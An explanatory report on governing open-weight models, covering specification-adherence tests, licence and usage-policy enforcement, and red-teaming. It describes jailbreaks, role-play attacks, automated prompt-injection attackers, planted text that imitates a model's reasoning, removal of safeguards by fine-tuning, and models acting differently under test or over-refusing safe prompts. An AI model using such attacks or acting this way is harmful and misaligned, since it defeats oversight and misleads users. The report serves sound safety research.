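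A downloaded copy of gpt-oss stays as it was in August 2025, but OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, including in October 2025 and, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), on 18 August 2026. A tester who uses the latest text may mark gpt-oss down for breaking a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

### Turning clauses into tests

To test whether a model follows a specification, researchers need prompts that the model would answer differently if it ignored a clause. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) generated such prompts automatically. Under one clause of the Model Spec, for example, the assistant should be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 proposed situations where that clause would matter, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. It then wrote prompts for each situation, and a judge model rated how well each prompt tested the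 clause. The researchers kept 20 prompts per clause and checked a small sample by hand.

They derived 2,360 prompts from the Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the Sparrow rules, and gave them to 16 models from six developers. A judge model read each answer with the clause and decided whether the answer complied. The researchers' main measure was whether a developer's model satisfied the developer's own rules according to the developer's own model:

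| Developer | Clauses | Prompts | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

This is an easy test to pass, since a company's model might be expected to approve of its own answers. But readers can't use the figures to rank the companies' honesty, because each company had different rules, prompts and judges. The figures also don't measure how often violations occur in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers.

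OpenAI's own test suite relies more on people. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt and its rubric, a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. In one example, the developer's instructions limit a bot to one haiku per response and the user asks for three, so only a single haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7 five times. A median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

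By this measure, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which may have raised its score. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The suite has fewer than three prompts per clause on average and avoids trick questions, and older models are graded against rules written after their training. The published results cover only closed models, but OpenAI released the suite, so anyone can run it on gpt-oss.

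The instructions to the judge also affect the score. Under the grading prompt in *SIGMA* (2026), the judge must first decide whether a clause is relevant, and then accept a response that correctly declines a baited question. This is fair to a cautious model, but a lenient judge could also reward a model that refuses too much. Results from such a grader therefore need to be paired with a separate test for needless refusals.

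### Contradictory and vague clauses

A model can also fail because no answer would satisfy the document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They had models write requests that brought pairs of values from a list of 3,307 into conflict, then gave more than 300,000 of these requests to twelve leading models. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Where the scores differed widely between models, the researchers suspected that the specification gave poor guidance.

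They checked this with five OpenAI models and the Model Spec. All five models broke the Spec in 0.7% of the scenarios where they largely agreed with one another, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In some of those cases, two rules conflicted. For instance, when a user requests risky information that has a plausible research use, "assume best intentions" conflicts with the rules on preventing harm.

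Those percentages come from a majority vote of three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If one judge's objection is enough, 9.7% becomes 49.4%. On 5,000 answers, Claude found fault with 48.1% and o3 with 35.5%, so the same answers would score about 52% or 65% for adherence, depending on the judge. The three judges' agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one disputed case, a parent had requested a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum because nothing in it was false, while Claude rejected it because leaving out established science made it unreliable.

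Differences between models can come from their training and ability as well as from the document, so Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the text of the Model Spec directly in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They split it into 405 rules, each with a requirement and a condition under which it applies. When rules at different authority levels conflict, the higher one wins. Two rules at the same level are inconsistent if some situation meets both conditions but no response can meet both requirements, even after taking the Spec's examples and exceptions into account. The researchers used a language model to search groups of related rules for such situations, and it reported 13. They confirmed five by hand and sent them to OpenAI, which responded positively.

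In one confirmed case, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to a piece of code and reply with only code, but the code contains a syntax error. The model has to break either the rule against changing anything the user did not ask to change or the rule that requires code that runs.

Five confirmed conflicts among 405 rules is fewer than the Zhang study might suggest. But Zhang and colleagues counted scenarios, and one badly drafted clause can cause problems in thousands of them. They also counted ambiguities as faults, which Xie and colleagues did not look for. Xie and colleagues may also have missed some contradictions.

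Ambiguity is the harder problem for a tester. A clause can be scored only if it rules out some answers and readers agree on which ones. The Swiss charter forbids the AI to present itself as a licensed professional, which is easy to check. It also calls for "a clear line" between helpful assistance and overreach, without saying where that line is. A judge model will still score that clause, but the score reflects the judge's own opinion of what counts as overreach. A clause can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user asked Zhang and colleagues' test models how to build weapons for self-defence, some refused and suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others only refused, and the judges passed both kinds of answer.

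Precise wording can go wrong too. The Model Spec told the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice, with disclaimers. Judges in the *SpecEval* test therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. A model trained with those judges would learn to withhold CPR instructions.

### Why adherence does not prove training

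Suppose a model scores well against a specification. How strongly this suggests that the developer trained on the document depends on the ratio

P(high score | trained on it) / P(high score | not trained on it)

For most clauses the ratio is close to one, because specifications largely require behavior that any well-behaved assistant shows. In Ahmed and colleagues' results, Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec better overall than OpenAI's models did, although Anthropic presumably did not train them on it.

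Compliance with unusual clauses is better evidence that a developer trained a model towards its guidelines. Under the Model Spec at the time, refusals were supposed to be about one sentence long, with a brief apology and no lecture. Only the GPT models did well on that clause, which fits the claim that OpenAI trained them towards the Spec. Anthropic seems to have applied the same logic to its own models. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's test concentrates on 40 areas where following the constitution means behaving differently from a generic, well-behaved model.

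Two other explanations remain even for unusual clauses. The specification may be in the prompt. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a Qwen model with a constitution in its prompt correctly answered 98.3% of 240 questions about that constitution. The recommended system prompt for Apertus also contains a summary of the Swiss charter. Outsiders may not see such a prompt when the model runs on a company's server, but with downloaded weights they can leave it out and test again. The model may also have learned the behaviour from text that another developer's model wrote. Thinking Machines lists synthetic data among the sources for Inkling, and nobody can tell from the finished weights which models' behaviours that data passed on.

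Users can occasionally extract the guidelines from a model. In late November 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce about 14,000 tokens of a text on its intended character, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was genuine. Long passages that match an unpublished document are much stronger evidence that the model was trained on it than good behaviour is. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that a document wasn't used, because the methods described above can train a model on a clause without showing it the wording.

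A low score doesn't show that the developer ignored its specification either. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a new version of its specification, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation.

### Are specifications just publicity?

A company chooses what goes into its specification, so a sceptic can reasonably see it as advertising. Chan points out that a published specification is unlikely to reveal objectionable behaviour, such as a secret loyalty built into the model. Chan also warns that pressure to report good scores could push companies to make clauses vaguer or drop difficult ones. Some promises don't apply to open weights. OpenAI pledges never to use system messages to make ChatGPT less objective, but it can't hold other companies that host gpt-oss to that pledge.

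Even so, outsiders can hold the company to a self-serving document. When the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter its users, critics could point out that the Model Spec already ruled out flattery, without having to argue that flattery is bad. Similarly, Xie and colleagues could find the five contradictions they reported to OpenAI only because the text was public.

When a developer publishes no guidelines for its model, outside testers have to judge the model by someone else's. Ahmed and colleagues could compare DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models only with the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the models' developers can reply they never promised to follow. Inkling's developer had its own standard, and paid testers used it. But a reader who has only the weights and the announcement can't tell what Scale AI counted as a violation, and so can't repeat the test.

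## Usage policies and licences after release

A usage policy sets out what people may do with a model, whereas the guidelines in the previous section describe how the model should behave. The policy isn't in the weights, so it can't block a harmful request and fine-tuning can't remove it. It works only if users choose to follow it or somebody enforces it. Enforcement depends largely on the licence, the document in which a developer permits others to copy, change and use the weights.

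### Licences with and without limits on use

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, change, sell and pass on a work for any purpose, provided they keep the original notices. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source doesn't let a licence restrict the field of use, so a licence approved by the initiative can't forbid weapons work, for example.

Some developers publish a usage policy alongside a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, as Alibaba does for Qwen. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that the two documents conflict. Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly prohibit limits on use, but it grants broad rights unconditionally and gives a complete list of conditions for redistribution, which doesn't include following a usage policy. A developer who adds a usage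 policy is therefore trying to withdraw some of the rights the licence has already granted.

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, write limits on use into the licence itself. The best-known early example covers BLOOM, a language model from 2022. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, lists surveillance, disinformation and human-rights abuses as typical prohibited uses. Anyone who builds on a RAIL model is supposed to pass the restrictions on, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats failure to do so as a licence conflict. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. The Llama 3.1 version, reproduced in the security company CrowdStrike's documentation, requires users to follow Meta's separate usage policy.

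Chae and colleagues measured how common these arrangements were among the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. The last two rows were calculated by subtraction from their totals.

| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence with usage terms (Llama, RAILs, DeepSeek's own licence) | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate usage policy | 17 | 3.4% |
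| Another licence | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

Only 106 models, or 21.2%, came with a usage policy. The researchers left out Qwen's policy because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. That seems right, since someone who read everything published with a Qwen model would not learn that the policy exists. Qwen accounts for another 19.2% of the models, so counting its policy would nearly double the figure.

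### What happens when someone breaks a policy

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires users to agree that they "will not use, or allow others to use, Llama 4" for purposes including violence and terrorism. Someone who downloads Llama 4, runs it on a private computer and has it write recruitment posts for a terrorist group would breach the policy.

If someone used a private copy of Meta's model to write terrorist propaganda for social media, Meta would probably never notice, since it can't monitor private copies. The police or the social network would be more likely to notice, but they would be looking for terrorist propaganda, not a breach of Meta's terms. A hosting service might also notice if the person used one. Developers have disclosed little about enforcement, even where they can see what users do. In a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, open and closed, only three disclosed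 how they enforced their usage policies, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

If Meta did find out, it could try to sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that either would work well under American law. A copyright licence requires a copyright, and they think courts would probably not recognise one in weights, which can be seen as purely functional. Contract law is state law, and federal copyright law can override a contract that would create something like a copyright where none exists.

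A contract also requires agreement. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and never accepted. Someone who got the weights from a friend or a file-sharing site may never have seen the link.

These questions remain largely open because developers have hardly tested them. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against a user for breaking such terms. Courts have not rigorously tested RAILs either, according to an expert whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed, who warned that these licences can create a "false sense of security".

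A state can act against the misuse of a model without relying on the model's licence. Henderson and Lemley cite a civil suit that public lawyers in California filed in August 2024 against Sol Ecom and others. The complaint described how people had modified open image models to make intimate pictures of others without their consent. The lawyers sought an injunction and civil penalties under the state's business law, so their case didn't depend on what the models' licences allowed.

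Meta could also end the user's Llama licence. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' terms, Meta can do this after any breach and demand that the user delete all Llama materials immediately. That could be very expensive for a company with a product built on Llama, but the person writing recruitment posts can ignore the demand.

### Putting the card, the policy and the licence together

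Chae and colleagues propose that developers publish three documents that refer to one another. The model card would describe the model, the usage policy would set the norms, and the licence would make the policy legally binding. On the card, developers would state which other models shaped this one, how they did the safety tuning, and how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse.

One redraft of the Apache 2.0 licence covers models and their outputs, relies on "other rights" as well as intellectual property, and attaches Meta's Llama 4 policy as an exhibit. It would let the developer end the licence immediately after a serious breach.

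This would remove the contradiction between licence and policy. It wouldn't create a right in the weights if courts decide none exists, or help developers see what happens on private computers. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is hard and suggest other measures, such as having users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, letting the community report violations, and having platforms remove models that people repeatedly misuse. An acknowledgement that also covered the policy would probably help most in court, since users could no longer claim they never agreed to it, but it would not reach people who got a copy elsewhere. The researchers say it is an open question whether all these measures together would reduce misuse.

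Some critics also object to the goal of restricting use through licences. Another of the experts interviewed by Stinckwich and colleagues argued that people should be able to use open source without consulting its owner, and that even a term like "don't break the law" makes them ask which law is meant. Llama 4's list of prohibited uses begins with violating the law or the rights of others. Henderson and Lemley think it may be good that many of these terms are unenforceable, because such terms can deter honest research and limit competition. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban, though they accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse.

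### How restrictions disappear from the record

Most people who modify a model publish the result under a new name, with a new model card. The restrictions stay visible only if each of them repeats the terms. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked how often people repeat them. They collected 2,142,823 public repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and found about a million links between a model and one derived from it by fine-tuning, merging several models, compression or another such change.

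They then took the 1,916 models that had no known parent and carried restrictions on harmful use, and followed their descendants for up to ten steps. A program searched the licence texts for such restrictions. On 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled, 96% of the licences the program flagged did contain restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that contained them.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. After h steps, the fitted share is

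0.5^(h/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The half-life is measured in model generations, not time, so a busy community could get through three steps in a week.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether an outsider can determine from public records which restrictions apply to a model. They call a model undecidable if its own licence is missing or unclear, if an ancestor's is, or if it merges models with conflicting terms and the record doesn't settle which apply. The "governance horizon", which they define as the first step at which no more than 20% of descendants are decidable, is step seven.

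A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and publishes it under the MIT licence, the new licence no longer contains the restriction, but the model is decidable because an outsider can read both licences and see that the restriction was dropped. If someone merges a Llama model with one that has no stated licence, and keeps Meta's terms, the restriction is still visible, but the merged model is undecidable because one of the source licences is missing.

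| Steps from the restricted model | Still shows a restriction (fitted) | Decidable (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 9% |

The first column counts a model once for each line of descent and the second counts it only once, so the columns aren't shares of exactly the same group. Some of the undecidable models may have a clear licence, because the study codes a licence as unknown if it neither restricts harmful use nor appears on a list of permissive licences. Copyleft licences, which require derived works to carry the same licence, would apparently be coded as unknown.

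The seventh generation is also a less important boundary than the paper's title suggests. If the cut-off were 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be one step, because only 38% of direct descendants are decidable. Most descendants are within the first few steps, so the early loss of decidability affects far more models than later losses do.

Xu and colleagues compared this with PyPI, the main public index of Python software, where strict licence terms also weaken over the first two steps but then roughly level off. They attribute the difference to packages listing the software they depend on in a form that programs can read. The comparison is loose because, for PyPI, they measured how strict the licences were, not whether an outsider could determine the terms.

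A licence obligation can remain legally binding after a model's documentation stops mentioning it, but anyone who wants to honour or enforce it first has to find out that it exists. Tests on the weights can sometimes identify the earlier model from which a model was derived, and therefore the original licence.

### What platforms could change

Xu and colleagues simulated Hugging Face filling in missing licence information. In one design, a model without clear terms inherits the strictest terms found among its ancestors. In another, the platform requires a declaration, and any model with no usable ancestor counts as restricted by default. The table shows how the average horizon, in steps, varies with the number of models with unclear terms that the platform addresses.

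| Share of unclear models dealt with | Inherit the strictest terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

A third design, in which a model inherits terms only if its ancestors' terms agree, did about as well as inheriting the strictest terms. Inheritance does little at moderate rates because many models have no ancestor with clear terms. The results at 75% are very uncertain, with the horizon under either design in the table ranging from seven or eight steps to more than thirty, depending on which models the platform happened to fix.

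Mandatory declaration looks much better, but part of its advantage comes from the default. Marking a model as restricted when nobody upstream restricted it fills a gap in the record with incorrect information. It could also discourage legitimate use of models whose makers forgot to choose a licence. Asking uploaders to choose a licence before publishing would avoid this for new models, but not for the millions already published.

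### Where policies still help

Usage policies mainly influence people who want to comply or have something to lose. The developers of Bode, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, repeated Meta's rules in their own *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers and public bodies to write in if they are unsure whether the terms allow what they plan to do. A hospital or university is likely to ask, and it can learn from a policy which uses the developer considers unsafe.

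Policies and licences also give platforms grounds to remove public copies, often without a court ruling on the claim. In March 2023, GitHub applied a copyright notice from Meta (2023) to an entire network of 403 linked repositories. In May 2026, the Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing models' refusals, took down its altered Llama models after a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to a repost of the project's statement (Techyon, *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*). The tool also works on other developers' models.

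Platforms also have their own rules, but apply them unevenly. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in October Hugging Face removed a model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions. In July, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. Its policy doesn't clearly cover these, because a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for an attack.

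Finally, written terms help to settle who is responsible. Databricks, a data company that hosts models for other businesses, lists each model's licence and usage policy in *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. A customer who then breaks the Llama policy can't easily claim not to have known about it, and Databricks has a written basis for holding the customer responsible.

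## Red-teaming and worst-case tests before release

A usage policy can't stop people who ignore it from misusing a model. So before release, developers red-team their models to find prompts that produce harmful answers, and then train the models to respond differently. Red-teaming usually tests a model with its safeguards in place. The developer of an open-weight model also needs a worst-case test, which measures what the model can do once somebody has removed the safeguards.

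### The red-teaming cycle

Suppose a developer is worried about fraud. One round of red-teaming might go like this:

1. The developer puts fraud on a list of threats and writes instructions for the testers.
2. It recruits testers, who may be experts on scams, contractors, members of the public or other language models.
3. The testers try to get the model to help with fraud, sometimes in a single prompt and sometimes over a long conversation.
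4. A person or another model grades each answer. A swindler's speech in a short story may be harmless, while a working script for a scam call is not.
5. The developer turns the failures into training data. It can write a safe answer to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning, or use the harmful answer as the rejected one in direct preference optimisation.
6. It tests the new model on the old prompts, on new ones, and on harmless questions about fraud, which the model should still answer.

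The instructions given to testers affect how many failures they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods. In one exercise, Anthropic told its testers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisations named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some exercises gave testers half an hour and others two weeks.

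To measure the effect, the researchers rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then used each of the 45 versions to make 100 attacks on each of five open-weight models. Instructions that named either only a broad kind of harm, such as physical harm, or one particular danger produced more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples, and less often when they defined the harm.

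The findings on examples and definitions are less certain because they rest on five original texts that also differed in other ways. The attacker was a model, and people may react differently to the same wording. Still, a developer who reports how often attacks succeeded should also publish the instructions given to the attackers, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a low rate reflects a safe model or a narrow assignment.

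### Llama 2 and Phi-3

Meta relied heavily on human testers for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. Touvron and colleagues, in *Llama 2* (2023), describe teams that included more than 350 people, among them specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They measured how many prompts each tester found per hour that drew a rule-breaking answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new candidate model also refused 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds. Successes per hour are a useful measure of how much effort an attack takes, but the rate can also fall because testers run out of ideas.

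Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle the company used for Phi-3, a family of small models it released from April 2024. The safety team assembled training data, trained the model, and ran automatic tests to choose a candidate. A separate red team then attacked the candidate, and its findings went into the next round of training data. The company repeated this cycle several times.

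The red team imitated users who simply asked for harmful content and users who tried well-known jailbreaks or disguised their requests, using both single prompts and longer conversations. The team automated much of the work with its own software, PyRIT, which can write prompts, score answers and use GPT-4 to simulate an attacker. People then checked the scores and corrected any errors.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average to a set of prompts from the red team. This improvement may not carry over fully to new attacks, because the red team's findings had also guided the training. A fairer test would use prompts from people who had no part in the earlier rounds.

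Microsoft also measured needless refusals with XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that a model might mistake for unsafe:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Microsoft says that models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But Llama 3 refused more harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini and only about a tenth as many harmless ones, so many of the refusals of harmless prompts seem avoidable.

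For Phi-3.5, released that August, the red team brought in fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The larger model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all three languages and English. But role-play over several turns got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. Microsoft published this weakness along with the results. The red team imitated two kinds of user, both of whom could only write prompts, so the exercise didn't show the effect of changing the weights.

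### Automated attackers

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write the attacks. The attacking model writes a prompt, reads the answer and revises the prompt, as many times as the budget allows. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built an early open system, WildTeaming, which identifies and reproduces tactics people have used in jailbreaks. According to Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), WildTeaming found up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems. Ai2 used it to create a safety training set of 262,000 examples.

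OpenAI has since trained an attacker on a much larger scale, using about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The attacker, GPT-Red, mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red received a reward when a valid attack succeeded against a defender, and the defender received one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

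OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2. In scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than the human contestants had. It also successfully attacked every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. The researchers consider robustness far from solved.

All of these models are closed, so OpenAI can train against a new attack and update the copy that everyone uses. With an open-weight model, anyone can keep running an automated attacker against the old version for as long as they like.

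HaloGuard is an open-weight filter that checks requests before they reach a model. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), each week people submit attacks for four days, and the developers spend three days retraining the filter on those that worked. They argue that a one-off contest tests a filter only at one point in time.

Developers still use people to judge some answers and experts to check automatic grading. Microsoft wanted testers to judge whether an answer would make a user uncomfortable or whether users would trust it too readily. OpenAI had a model grade long answers about biological threats and compared its grades with those of a biosecurity specialist.

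### Public contests

A contest brings in people with ideas the developer wouldn't have had. An early contest used a version of the fully open model OLMo with a separate filter. Contestants reported flaws to a panel of judges, according to one winner's account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

OpenAI held a larger contest for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. It launched the contest on 5 August 2025, the day it released the weights, with a $500,000 prize fund, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI wanted vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before, according to Weedon (2025) in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. MCML, a German research centre with a team near the top, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries in *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The judges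 chose ten winners, including the company Holistic AI.

Several entries found weaknesses that a list of harmful questions would miss. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) reports that the model fixated on numerical targets. When told to delete a certain share of files, it often prioritized the target over an instruction to protect important ones. The same entry found the model strongly resistant to standard harmful prompts. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner, a prize-winning participant, reports that another team got the model to treat invented text in the user's message as its own reasoning about policy, and that the trick also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. ndurner also describes the workshop where fifteen teams presented their work.

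The contest began after the weights were public, so it could not improve the released model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what it changed as a result. It may have used the findings in later models. GPT-Red, for instance, produced a similar attack in which planted text imitates the defender's reasoning, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks. But nothing published connects this work to the contest.

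In another contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, people tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injections. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants on 13 leading models. Participants broke every model at least once, but some far more often than others, and the more capable models weren't always more robust. Attacks that worked on the most robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Developers of less robust open-weight models therefore also have to consider attacks first devised for other developers' models.

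### What a clean result means

Suppose testers make n attempts and the model resists all of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean attempts, the bound is 0.3%. An attacker who keeps trying can exploit even a lower rate, since the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the failure rate per try.

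| Attempts | Upper bound on the failure rate if all attempts fail | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.99% |

If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, a developer who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who later makes the same number of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that hosts the model on its own server might notice the attempts and close the account long before the thousandth, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can automate the attempts and run them overnight.

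The same arithmetic applies to the Gray Swan contest. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so even one that failed once in 10,000 attempts would have had an 85% chance of failing at least once. It is therefore not very surprising that all 13 models failed at least once, and how often each one failed is more informative.

The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Suppose 1,000 prompts consist of 20 ideas, each worded 50 ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then made only 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 14% instead of 0.3%.

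A test result also applies only to attempts like those the testers made. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b gave a safe answer every time on the company's standard test of requests for help with non-violent crime, but only 69.2% of the time on a harder test with long conversations closer to real use. For violent crime, the figures were 100% and 81.7%. OpenAI says that its recent models do so well on the standard test that the test no longer helps to measure progress.

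Real attackers also learn from their failures. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared an attacker that made all its attempts independently with one that saw the result of each attempt before making the next. With the same number of attempts, the adaptive attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of attempts rose. The 3/n rule does not apply to such an attacker, because its chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

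Grading errors can make the measured failure rate too low or too high. If a grader misses half of the harmful answers, 1,000 attempts with no recorded failures allow a true rate of up to 0.6%. If it instead catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, 1,000 attempts at a true rate of 0.1% will produce about ten false alarms for each real failure. An automated attacker that trains on such scores may learn to exploit the grader's errors instead of drawing harmful answers from the model. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) therefore treats separating real successes from scoring artefacts as a central challenge.

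The model may also behave differently during a test. Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which would make a test that finds no problems less reliable, however many attempts it included.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

These problems all concern a model that still has its safeguards. Once someone removes them, the refusal rate is a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how much the model can help an attacker. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to measure this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They asked how capable a skilled attacker could make the model, and whether releasing it would give people anything that existing models didn't.

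The standard came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity but left out the framework's third area, AI that improves itself, because the model was not close to High there.

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but could not train a model like OpenAI's from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the company's open-weight model further until it almost never refused, without any loss of general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI has not released these versions.

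For comparison, they used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High level. In biology, they also used three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test of the altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | Below | About the same | Above |
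| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point above | About the same as Kimi K2 | Below the experts' most common answers |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below | Clearly above | Below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested | Not tested |

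The released model had scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Once the refusals were removed, it scored higher than the experts. Its original score was therefore not evidence that it lacked the knowledge.

On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek. According to OpenAI, SecureBio still judged it less reliable than o3 overall. In the study, the altered model scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, but OpenAI's model card puts o3 first. The model card covers the final version of the model, while the study tested a near-final one.

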